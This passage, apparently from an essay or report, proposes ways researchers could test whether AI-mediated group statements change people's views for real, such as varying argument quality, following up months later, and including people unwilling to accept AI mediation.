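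Researchers could test whether people had changed their views because of the reasons given by showing some groups a polished statement with weak arguments and others a clumsy statement with strong ones. They could also vary which side the mediator presented first. Asking members privately several months later would show which changes had lasted. Asking them about a new kind of patient, whom the group's statement did not cover, would help to show whether they shared a view or had only agreed on the wording.

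Researchers would also need to include people who would rather not deal with an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups are much less willing than others to accept AI mediation. If those groups stayed away, researchers could not assume that the rest of the population shared any values the system's users had in common.
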